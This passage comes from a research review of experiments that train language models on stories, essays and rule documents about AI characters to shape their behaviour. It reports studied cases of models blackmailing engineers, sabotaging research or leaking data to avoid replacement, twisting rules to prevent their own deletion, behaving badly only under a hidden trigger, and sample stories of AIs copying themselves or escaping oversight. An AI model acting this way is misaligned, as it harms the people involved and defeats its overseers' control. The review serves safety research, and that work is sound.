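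The method is somewhat biased toward the persona account. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text, so it was suited to finding features that pretraining had created and could have missed a mechanism that arose only during fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in interpretability research generally.

### Training on a character's answers

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models generalize more broadly from a bad character than from bad information. They had a model answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance under hidden instructions to be evil, sycophantic (too eager to agree) or prone to making things up. They then fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), on these answers. For comparison, they trained other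 copies on the kind of wrong advice that Wang and colleagues had used.

The copies trained on evil answers scored much higher for harmful intent on a varied set of test questions than the copies trained on wrong advice, which scored close to zero. Wrong advice also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, while the evil answers left them almost unchanged. Su and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changed the models' character and left their knowledge intact.

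The result fits the persona account, since honest people often give wrong advice but rarely give openly malicious advice. However, the two sets of answers differed in content as well as in the speaker's character. An evil speaker's answers contain threats and harmful suggestions, which a model could learn to produce without representing any character. It is also unclear why wrong advice had so little effect here when it had a large effect on GPT-4o.

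In a further experiment, Su and colleagues trained models on 500 bad answers paired with a trigger, such as a rare word at the start of the question, and 500 good answers with no trigger. The models showed the bad trait when the trigger was present and stayed near their normal level without it. Ordinary tests, which lack the trigger, can therefore miss such a character.

### An AI by another name

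A name can work as a cue of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a staged scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and varied only the AI's name. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

They attribute this to when in training each expectation arose. Safety training had shaped a character called Claude, mainly in chats. The scenario reads like the opening of a dramatic story, and when it used another name, the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. The name Claude might also have helped for a more mundane reason, such as making the scenario look more like a test. Comparing names alone can't rule this out.

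On either explanation, good behaviour partly depended on a name. A company that builds a product on Claude can rename the assistant, so a value that depends on the name could be lost. Stories about other AIs could help. Kutasov and colleagues wrote theirs to change what a base model expects of AI systems in general, outside the Claude persona. A story about Marrow would serve that purpose, but an essay that only describes Claude might not.

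### What "Claude" thinks and what "you" think

Text about Claude has a related weakness. After training models on documents about Claude's constitution, Kutasov and colleagues asked them open-ended questions about values in two versions, one asking what Claude thinks and the other asking what "you" think. The models scored differently on the two versions. The gap remained when later chat training included careful answers in line with the constitution, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released.

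Kutasov and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model doesn't fully attach to the Claude persona. On the persona account, articles about Claude are evidence about a character of that name, and a model can learn them without answering as that character, just as it can learn about Napoleon without answering as Napoleon. Wording may also explain part of the gap, because a question about Claude calls for a fact while a question to "you" calls for an opinion. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a model only with questions about Claude could mistake knowledge of the character for a change in the assistant.

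### Training text in the first person

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose rewriting pretraining text as the experience of one continuing narrator, so that the assistant is "I" from the start. They object that pretraining now mixes the voices of many authors and gives the model no single point of view. Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, the narrator would say, "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*." Elsewhere, the narrator would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land.

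Aydin and colleagues expect the model to acquire a default character that connects its knowledge with its values, making it harder to use one without the other. They would also order the material from simple to difficult, as in a child's education. They admit that the developer would have to choose the values before training begins and use existing models to rewrite an enormous amount of text, and that customers might find the base model less adaptable.

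The proposal includes no experiment, and its example shows a difficulty. *Moby Dick* opens with "Call me Ishmael", so the rewritten text has two speakers who say "I", and the model must learn that only one of them is its default character. Ordinary pretraining text is also full of first-person narrators, some of them murderers. The model therefore can't learn which values are the assistant's from the word "I" alone. It would have to learn this from the consistent frame around the text.

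A developer could test the idea on a much smaller scale by writing the Marrow story in three versions, with Marrow, Claude or "I" as the one who hands over the pumps. De Graaf and colleagues did something similar with human readers by telling one story from two viewpoints. The developer could then train a model on each version and compare how often the assistant accepts shutdown under its usual name and under other names.

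### How much text it takes to change the odds

Marks and colleagues discuss a stricter version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning works like updating on evidence. The model starts with some probability for each character the assistant might be, and each training passage raises the probability of the characters who would have produced it. A simple calculation with invented numbers can then compare a story with exposition.

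Suppose there are only two candidates, a principled persona and an unprincipled one, and the odds are 3 to 1 against the principled one. Call a passage telling if the principled persona is 1.5 times as likely to produce it as the other. By Bayes' rule, each telling passage multiplies the odds in favour of the principled persona by 1.5, so after n passages they are

odds = (1/3) × 1.5ⁿ

Three passages bring the odds to slightly better than even, and ten bring them to about 19 to 1 in favour, a probability of 95%. Ten informative passages take 500 words of exposition if there is one in every 50 words, but 10,000 words of a story if there is only one in every 1,000 because the rest describes rain, pumps and conversation.

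The calculation treats a stated principle and a character's choice as equally strong evidence, which is doubtful. An unprincipled character can easily recite a principle but is less likely to give something up for it. Suppose such a sacrifice in a story multiplies the odds by 9.

| Text | Words per telling passage | Each passage multiplies the odds by | Passages needed for at least 19 to 1 | Words needed |
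|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposition | 50 | 1.5 | 10 | 500 |
| Story | 1,000 | 1.5 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Story with costly choices | 1,000 | 9 | 2 | 2,000 |

Exposition still needs only a quarter as many words as stories do. But the calculation also counts every passage as new evidence, which overstates the effect of exposition, because the tenth paraphrase of a principle adds little to the first nine. If only the first three counted, the odds would stop at about 1.1 to 1, however much text followed. Stories can be repetitive too, but different plots can show the same value under different pressures.

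The sum includes only two candidates, so it can't represent a third persona who behaves well only when someone is watching. That persona would produce most of the same telling passages, so they would be weak evidence against it. A passage about an unobserved choice would be stronger evidence, such as the one in which Marrow could leave the order in the queue without anyone noticing.

The calculation's largest omission is whose character the evidence concerns. It treats every passage as evidence about the assistant, but a story about Marrow is primarily evidence about Marrow, and the gap between "Claude" and "you" suggests that even exposition about Claude only partly carries over to the assistant. If each passage multiplied the assistant's odds by only 1.05, reaching 19 to 1 would take 83 passages.

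Training also isn't literally Bayesian, and Marks and colleagues think the strict version of the account is somewhat too strong for the evidence. The number of words matters less than the calculation suggests, because models write training text cheaply and developers use millions of words of it. Stories may be worth using even at twenty times the length of exposition if they change the assistant in ways that exposition does not.

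### How complete the persona account is

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant persona explains. The possibilities range from a network that has aims of its own and only plays the assistant to one that is like a simulator, where all goals belong to the simulated characters. Some odd behaviour seems to belong to no character, such as when a model calls 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and corrects itself in the next line. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the network portraying the assistant badly, much as an author's ignorance can make a clever character say something foolish. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the persona account harder to refute.

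Another of their tests shows the assistant's preferences in text written as the user. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message that promised it a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, Sonnet 4.5's base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Training aimed at the assistant had therefore changed how the model wrote the user's words. Stories about other AIs rely on the opposite effect, in which another character influences the assistant, and the coin test doesn't show that this happens.

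The account may also become less accurate as developers use more RL. Marks and colleagues expect much longer post-training to leave more room for goals that belong to no persona. Their impression was that the account had not become less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this.

### Damage to the cast

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning, besides selecting a character, damages a model's ability to portray distinct ones. Selection alone would leave the other characters intact. They fine-tuned copies of four models, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on insecure code and other copies on secure code. Each copy then answered a 30-question survey about moral values ten times as each of 100 personas.

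Training on insecure code pushed the answers towards the ends of the scale. For GPT-4o, the share of answers at either extreme rose from 19% to 73%. The personas also became less consistent, and a measure of how closely repeated answers agreed fell by 75% on average across the four models. A loss of general ability doesn't seem to explain these changes, since none of the models did detectably worse on a knowledge test. In one Qwen model, the internal activity produced by different personas also varied along fewer independent directions after the training.

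Fine-tuning on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers, to 48%, and lowered the consistency measure by 60% on average, so much of the effect comes from narrow fine-tuning of any kind. Costa and Vicente accept that a shift towards a darker character and a general loss of detail can happen together, so their results qualify the persona account without overturning it. They didn't train on stories. A varied set of stories might preserve the model's range of characters better than thousands of similar coding answers, but a developer would have to test this.

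### Harmful conduct and a good self-description

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, examined whether a misaligned model has one consistent character. They fine-tuned copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on six kinds of bad data. They then gave each copy descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked it to choose the one it resembled more.

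Copies trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of trials. Copies trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned AI every time, but they also gave harmful answers. When Weckauff and colleagues took the worst of ten answers to each test question, the copy trained on bad legal advice gave a harmful answer to 92% of the questions and the copy trained on bad security advice to 97%. When shown one of its harmful answers beside an invented alternative, the copy trained on insecure code picked its own as the more likely only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

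A defender of the persona account could reply that hypocrites also do harm and think well of themselves. But if the account fits both patterns, it should predict which training data will produce each one, and it doesn't yet. Preliminary analysis of the models' internals suggests that they represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment largely independently. If good values work the same way, a story or an essay could improve how a model describes itself without changing its conduct.

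## Experiments that train models on stories about AI

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed that machines could learn a society's values from its stories. Their system, Quixote, rewarded an agent for following the usual course of events in crowdsourced stories. In the paper's example, this teaches a robot sent to fetch a prescription to wait in line and pay instead of robbing the pharmacy.

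Quixote had to convert stories into rewards before an agent could learn from them, but a language model can train on the text directly. In 2026, two groups published experiments that trained language models on stories about AI. Geodesic Research, a project based in Cambridge, trained small models from scratch on documents about invented AIs, some of them stories. Anthropic added stories to the training of its own, much more capable models.

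### Four models with different texts about AI

Fiction, news and safety research describe many machines that deceive their makers or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to choose harmful actions when a prompt casts it as an AI. The paper calls this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The baseline model received this data unchanged. For the filtered model, they replaced most documents that mention AI with other text. Two more models received the unchanged data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The researchers trained each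 version only once because a full run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so they can't say how much the results would vary by chance.

To test the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI risk. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The harmful action usually offers the AI some benefit, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the harmful action, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question.

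The questions nearly always have a clear right answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the harmful action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A few questions are debatable. In one, sharing safety information through an unauthorised channel counts as good conduct for an AI.

### Case studies, news reports and some fiction

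The researchers took 2,671 of the questions from articles, blog posts, essays and podcasts. For each of these, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the good action and about as many in which it takes the bad one. The researchers instructed the models to explain what the AI did, why, and why it rejected the alternative, without quoting the answer options. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers generated no documents for them.

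The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. Only the science fiction and the film summaries are plainly stories. One summary is about Lumen, an AI that designs its own successors and decides that good values matter more than extra power. Most of the others are exposition about invented events, such as a news report on a laboratory exercise in which an AI chooses to make its reasoning easier for people to follow.

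The papers and lectures in this collection also tend to follow one AI from a dilemma to a decision, so the division isn't sharp. The main results pool all six forms, so they can't show whether the science fiction had more or less effect than the textbook chapters.

The "good" documents also vary in quality. In a sample lecture, an AI turns down a foreign government's offer of computing power, partly to preserve its own autonomy, but it has already copied itself to outside servers. Under Claude's constitution, the copying would be a serious breach if the AI did it to escape control. In a sample passage from a thriller, an AI that has escaped human oversight considers attacking its makers but decides to reflect on its purpose instead. It doesn't try to restore the oversight. Both AIs choose the better of two actions, but a developer might not want a model to imitate everything else about them.

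### From 45% to 9%

The table gives the misalignment scores before any chat training.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions, without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unchanged, plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unchanged, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |
| Most AI text removed, plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 4% | 4% |

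Documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the score by 36 points on the questions they matched and by 34 points on the textbook questions, which covered situations the researchers had written no documents about. The textbook questions are a fairly mild test of generalisation, though, because they have the same two-option format and deal with similar risks.

The score fell from 45% to 9% without any filtering of the model's other training data. Filtering that data as well lowered the score only a little further, to 4%. Tice and colleagues conclude that a developer gains more by adding good examples than by removing bad ones. They suggest that filtering leaves a model with little information about the temptations an AI might face, while the added documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

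Filtering alone lowered the score, which supports the idea that ordinary text about AI does some harm. But it doesn't show that stories about evil robots are to blame, because the filter flagged both text about villains such as HAL 9000 and neutral technical writing that mentioned machine learning or neural networks. In all, it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

Another difficulty is that the baseline's 45% is close to the 50% a model would score by guessing. The baseline also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The added documents might have helped partly by making the situations easier to understand. But the filtered model, which had seen the least about AI, scored further from 50% than the baseline did, so familiarity with AI can't be the whole explanation.

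The documents also lowered scores on tests of general ability. After chat training, the model trained on the good documents throughout averaged 45% on seven such tests, compared with 49% for the baseline and 47% when the documents were added only at a later stage. On a personality test given before chat training, the good documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed broad traits such as extraversion. The researchers take this as a sign that documents about high-stakes decisions have a fairly narrow effect on character.

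### Documents about badly behaved AIs

In the main experiment, documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect. They raised the score from 45% to 51% on matching questions and left it at 40% on the textbook questions. The effect was much larger when the documents came late in training.

Tice and colleagues also trained models that received synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage of one billion tokens at the end. Both kinds of model received about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth of the amount spread over pretraining in the main experiment.

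| When the documents came | Badly behaved AIs: matching / textbook | Well-behaved AIs: matching / textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | 51% / 40% | 9% / 6% |
| Midtraining only | 67% / 60% | 6% / 4% |
| Extra stage at the end | 74% / 68% | 1% / 1% |

Scores of 67% and 74% are well above chance, so these models had become more likely to choose what the AIs in the documents chose. This is the study's clearest evidence that bad examples can make a model worse, and it is stronger evidence than the 51% score.

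It is unclear why ten times as much text had less effect. The researchers also have no explanation for why, in the main experiment, the score of the model trained on bad documents fell sharply early in midtraining, even though they were still adding bad documents at the same rate. For developers, the practical result is encouraging because training an existing model on good documents can work about as well as starting again.

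These results all come from small models answering multiple-choice questions. Part of the benefit remained after chat training, but when OpenAI trained a larger model on the same documents, the effect faded in more realistic tests.

### A friendly machine in *Huckleberry Finn*

Tice and colleagues also tried training data that consisted entirely of fiction. They had public-domain novels and other stories rewritten to include a kind, dependable AI. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The collection contained 5,219 texts and about 880 million tokens, an average of roughly 169,000 tokens per text, the length of a long novel. A second collection contained stories about a virtuous being that went by an invented symbol instead of a name.

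Models trained on either collection did much worse on the misalignment questions than models trained on the documents written around particular dilemmas. The researchers offer several possible reasons. The documents resembled the test, whereas most of the stories did not involve the high-stakes situations in the questions. The stories also devoted many of their tokens to plot, scenery and other characters, and the good AI was often not the main character. Finally, a model of this size may be unable to generalise from a story about kindness on a raft to a decision about its own successor.

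The result is a reason not to assume that any story with a good AI in it will help. It is weaker evidence against the story format itself, because the two kinds of text differed in content as well as format. A fairer comparison would have used stories about an AI that designs its successor or finds a fault in another AI's code.

### The prompt for Anthropic's first stories

Kutasov and colleagues turned to stories while trying to explain why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a staged test. They considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect. Or safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction.

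They came to favour the third explanation and could test it with stories. If a model behaves badly because of how AIs are depicted in its pretraining text, adding stories about better-behaved AIs to that text should improve its behaviour even when the later training stays the same.

A base model wrote the stories, so instead of a request the researchers gave it the beginning of a document that a story would naturally complete. The prompt works in this order:

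1. It introduces Anthropic's specification for how Claude thinks and behaves, and includes the full text.
2. It explains that Anthropic trained Claude to understand the specification and then asked it for fictional stories about superintelligent AI.
3. It announces one of these stories, of a given length, and points out that the AI in it "inhabits and embodies the model spec".
4. It gives a title and stops, and the base model writes what comes next.

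The prompt asks for a good character and leaves the plot almost entirely open. It doesn't mention blackmail, sabotage or any other test.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on a general set of chats. They trained another copy on only the chats. In honeypots, the copy trained on stories misbehaved significantly less. The base models in these experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned about it from the web.

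Fourteen million tokens is only about a thirty-fifth of what Tice and colleagues added during midtraining alone. The result supports the idea that expectations from pretraining contribute to the misbehaviour. However, the comparison copy received no extra documents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of good AI characters from the effect of any extra text about AI and ethics. The distinction matters because, in OpenAI's chat tests, documents about badly behaved AIs often helped as much as documents about well-behaved ones.

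### Traits that pass from a character to the assistant

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides more specific evidence that a model can pick up a trait from a character. The researchers fine-tuned models on short stories about people who help others, including one set in which the helpers become harmful after someone insults them. A model trained on that set did the same in ordinary chats. When a user asked about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, it gave careful advice at first, but after a rude message it recommended bypassing the breaker, which is there to prevent fires.

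Extra text about ethics would not explain this pattern, because the assistant's behaviour changed in response to the same cue as the characters' behaviour. The characters were human, so a character does not have to be an AI to influence the assistant. The texts barely count as stories, though, because they average between 500 and 1,000 words, consist largely of dialogue and have no clear plot.

The finding makes it more plausible that Anthropic's fictional AIs changed Claude's behaviour in the same way. It also means a developer has to check everything a sympathetic character does, including how the character reacts to rudeness.

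### Stories about reasoning and emotional skills

In a later set of stories, Kutasov and colleagues focused more on what goes on in the character's mind. A transcript can show that an AI refused to do something harmful, but a narrator can also describe how the AI decided and what the situation was like for it. The researchers wanted to demonstrate the kind of decision-making they hoped the assistant would learn.

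They also wanted the character to show good "mental health". They reasoned that a model learns about characters mostly from text about people, so a character with the habits of a psychologically healthy person might generalise as such a person would. The stories therefore show an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, often with an inner monologue.

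A story of this kind might involve no threat of shutdown and begin with a user who calls the assistant useless because a spreadsheet is wrong. The assistant notices an urge to apologise for everything. It checks the formula, finds that one of the two errors is its own, and says so without grovelling. When the user keeps insulting it, it offers to continue working on the spreadsheet but declines to engage with the insults.

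Anthropic's set contained about 12,000 stories and 30 million tokens. Many of the stories were about undramatic events, such as a hard conversation with a user. The researchers mixed them with their earlier documents, including documents about Claude's constitution, and compared this with training on the earlier documents alone. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour in honeypots by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. For example, a model that misbehaved in 30% of cases without the stories would misbehave in between 10% and 23% with them.

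The best-known result comes from training on a large collection that combined constitution documents with an emphasis on positive stories, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This drop can't be credited to the stories alone. Training on another large collection, of constitution documents with some stories among them, cut the rate from over 60% to 25%, so the documents may well account for much of the improvement.

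A model that blackmails someone in 19% of trials is still far from safe. Kutasov and colleagues expected larger document collections to lower the rate further, and they used document training alongside other safety training.

### Why the stories leave out blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues regarded blackmail as a symptom of a broader failure, so they avoided training on close copies of the blackmail test. The simplest way to reduce blackmail in the test would be to train on thousands of stories in which an AI discovers an engineer's affair and keeps quiet about it, but they thought this would probably leave the broader failure in place.

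Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios that resembled its honeypot tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

By contrast, if stories about spreadsheets and rude users reduce blackmail, the model must have learned something more general than how to respond to a blackmail plot. That may only be a different expectation of how AIs in stories behave.

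This gives Anthropic's result an advantage over that of Tice and colleagues, who wrote most of their documents around the test questions. Their textbook questions guard against memorised answers, but they resemble the documents much more than a blackmail scenario resembles a story about a spreadsheet.

### When fiction helped and when it didn't

Anthropic's stories reduced misbehaviour, while the rewritten novels of Tice and colleagues did little to reduce it. Several differences could explain this. Anthropic's models were far more capable, and larger models may draw broader lessons from a character's conduct. The later Anthropic stories were also short and centred on the AI's decisions, whereas a loyal companion in a novel of 169,000 tokens may face only a few real choices.

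The tests differed too. Tice and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions, as in an exam. Anthropic's honeypots read like the opening of a dramatic story, with named employees, secrets and a threat to the AI. Training on fiction could be especially effective when the test resembles fiction.

If so, the honeypot results may overstate how much the stories would help in ordinary work. A model might learn that AIs in thrillers behave well and still cut corners when fixing a program, because that task doesn't resemble a story. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the stories and one without, and giving both ordinary tasks where they could cheat.

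### What the comparisons leave open

None of Anthropic's experiments compared stories with an equal amount of exposition.

| What the researchers trained on | What they compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million tokens of stories | No document training | Significantly less misbehaviour in honeypots |
| Earlier documents plus 30 million tokens of stories | The earlier documents alone | 1.3 to 3 times less misbehaviour |
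| Constitution documents and stories together | The model without them | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% |

The first comparison shows that stories can be better than nothing, and the second shows that adding them to other documents can help. But in the second, the copy trained with stories also had 30 million more tokens of training text. Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail kept declining as they enlarged their document collections, up to about 350 million tokens. Adding 30 million tokens of essays instead might also have helped, especially if the original collection was small.

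A threefold reduction seems large for a modest increase in text, while a reduction by a factor of 1.3 could more easily come from quantity alone. Variety could also be a cause, because the stories differed from everything else in the collection, and Kutasov and colleagues found that varied training data helps in general. A new set of interviews or letters might have had a similar effect.

The researchers are also unsure which part of the stories matters. They believe the psychological content is important, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. Their first stories reduced misbehaviour even though the prompt for them did not ask for emotional skills, which makes this possibility worth taking seriously.

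A developer could test this by deleting the inner monologue and emotional description from the 12,000 stories while leaving what the AI says and does unchanged. Neutral description would have to replace the deleted passages to keep the length equal. If a model trained on the edited stories behaved as well as one trained on the originals, the characters' conduct would explain the good behavior.

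## Experiments that train models on explanations and rules

Stories made up only part of the text that Anthropic produced for document training. Much of the rest explained Claude's constitution through invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Researchers have also compared training on rules with and without reasons, and on chats where the assistant makes the right choice with and without explaining it. Reasons helped in most of these experiments. Stories often include reasons too, so some of the benefit credited to fiction may come from the reasons.

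### How Claude writes about its own constitution

A model that received ten thousand requests for an essay on the constitution would probably write much the same essay each time. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by having Claude work in stages:

1. Claude reads a preamble, which the researchers repeat at every later stage. It asks for documents that could exist in a world where Anthropic has published the constitution. Some of them should be neutral or critical.
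2. Claude expands its hundred or so types of document into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for doubting AI progress.
3. With the whole constitution in view, Claude drafts all the documents of a subtype in one session, which makes them more varied. A blog post may quote the constitution, but a science fiction story should not mention it.
4. The copy of Claude that rewrites a draft first lists where it departs from the constitution. The new version discusses Claude from the outside, except where it quotes Claude.
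5. The researchers score each document for consistency with the constitution and keep only the good ones.

The instructions forbid invented facts about the outside world, such as a made-up expert with credentials. Document training teaches facts well, including false ones, so an invented expert could later appear in Claude's answers. Any AI quoted in a document must also behave well, because the model might otherwise learn that it behaves badly itself.

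### Less blackmail with a larger collection

The collection that cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25% had over 300 million tokens, some of them in stories. The constitution doesn't directly mention scenarios like the blackmail test, so the model must have applied general principles to a new case, or at least changed its expectations of how an AI like Claude behaves.

Models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about values also blackmailed less. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had partly absorbed the constitution and not just memorised it. However, some models were trained on more text than others, which could have improved both scores, and the smaller training sets also contained a slightly different mix of documents.

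OpenAI got less consistent results from a similar amount of text. Its researchers trained a model on about 340 million tokens of the documents by Tice and colleagues. This improved the model's behavior in a blackmail test but made no significant difference on average when the model worked as an agent. The weaker result might be because those documents don't set out the principles that the model being trained is meant to follow, but the two companies also used different models, tests and later training. OpenAI lists training on documents about a model's own spec as a possible next step.

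### Documents teach facts better than chats do

Kutasov and colleagues turned each set of documents into chats with nearly the same content, and found that training on the documents taught the constitution better. It gave clearly better results on tests of factual recall and of whether the model made things up, but only slightly better results on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour.

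The researchers suggest that a model gets most of its facts from documents during pretraining and learns from chats how to use them. A chat in which the assistant recites facts the model doesn't know might teach the model those facts, but it might also teach it that the assistant tends to make things up on this subject.

Models can apply facts learned from documents to indirectly related tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 documents supporting a single false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model usually used such facts in tasks like writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It also usually kept the belief when another model argued against it for four turns. When the researchers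 instead put a false fact into the model's hidden instructions, the model often gave it up under pressure.

The method worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Varied documents also spread a belief further than paraphrases of one description. This suggests that documents discussing a constitution from many angles would work better than documents restating its rules. But the experiments tested beliefs about the world, and a model could learn that Claude is honest without becoming honest itself.

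Google DeepMind compared training Gemini 3 Flash on documents with training it on chats. The model learned to name the intended traits much better from documents, but the first models trained on them didn't reliably show those traits in conversation. The team spent many weeks without a positive result, often because the document training damaged the model's other abilities. Its later documents improved behaviour on most safety tests, while chats improved it on all of them.

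In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of compassion for animals, against 40% for the one trained on question-and-answer pairs. This is a bigger lead, but the documents also supplied far more text to learn from. The experiment also shows that exposition can change a model's judgments without commands. The documents described institutions that considered animal welfare and got better results, and sometimes added that AI assistants naturally feel such concern. They never told the model to care about animals or made a moral argument. They also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom they did not mention, than documents about urban density did.

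### One set of chats, two values

Li and colleagues train a model first on documents that discuss its spec and then on chats in which an assistant follows the spec. They call this method model spec midtraining.

Their cheese experiment shows what the documents contribute. The chats about cream cheese and Brie could reflect several values, so Li and colleagues wrote one spec that bases the preferences on affordability and another that bases them on American values. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then trained both copies on the same chats.

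The first copy then preferred affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents and then on general chats that didn't mention cheese showed the values more weakly.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two stages could work together. Suppose the model begins with a 5% chance of playing an assistant that values affordability, a 5% chance of playing one that values American things, and a 90% chance of playing one with neither value. Assume that the assistant with neither value is one hundredth as likely as either of the others to produce the cheese chats. The documents about affordability raise the first chance to 9% and lower the second to 1%.

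| Training | Affordability | American things | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Documents only | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Chats only | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Documents, then chats | 83% | 9% | 8% |

The chats are equally strong evidence for both values, so they can't distinguish between them. The documents make one value more likely than the other, but both remain unlikely until the chats rule out an assistant that has neither.

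This depends on the model treating the cheese preferences as a sign of the value. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the research, the documents had to present the preferences as a consequence of the value, and it wasn't enough for the two to appear together.

### From short chats to an email agent

Li and colleagues then wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to be calm about being replaced. After training on the documents, the models trained on short conversations of one question and one answer.

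The test, quite different in form, was the staged email scenario in which the model could avoid replacement by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained copies of the model without the documents, on chats that included the assistant's reasoning. This follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about their policies before answering.

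| Model | Starting rate of harmful actions | Chats with reasoning, no documents | Documents, then chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on both documents and chats worked much better than training on either alone. Chats without written reasoning worked better after the documents than chats with reasoning did alone. This could be useful to developers who read a model's reasoning to catch misconduct, because training on the reasoning may make it a less reliable guide.

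The advantage of the documents can disappear when there are enough chats. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer chats to reach a similar result. But as long as the chats included reasoning, 80,000 of them almost stopped Qwen3-32B from misbehaving even without the documents, so the test was too easy to show any difference.

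The spec also covers the subject of the test. The email scenario differed from the training data in format, but the model had already read at length about accepting replacement. Claude's constitution covers many more subjects, so Anthropic's drop in blackmail, though smaller, required wider generalisation.

For this test, Li and colleagues gave the documents to models that had already finished chat training, although their method normally starts from a base model. In an online discussion, a reader warned that a model that already has an identity might learn only which traits its developers want to see, and pretend to have them. Li and colleagues replied that they normally train on the documents before the model learns which assistant it is. They agreed that a very capable model might later recognise the documents as synthetic, and suggested making them more realistic and varied.

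### Rules with reasons and rules with subrules

Developers disagree about how much a spec should rely on rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that contains both background values and explicit rules. Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgment but keeps some firm rules.

Li and colleagues compared three versions of one spec: bare rules, rules with reasons, and rules with subrules. They used the same number of training tokens for each. Training on either of the longer versions reduced harmful actions in the email tests more than training on the bare rules did.

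They differed more in how often the models twisted their own rules to excuse harm, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. In The Decoder's example, a model treats its own deletion as an irreversible action that its rules require it to prevent.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

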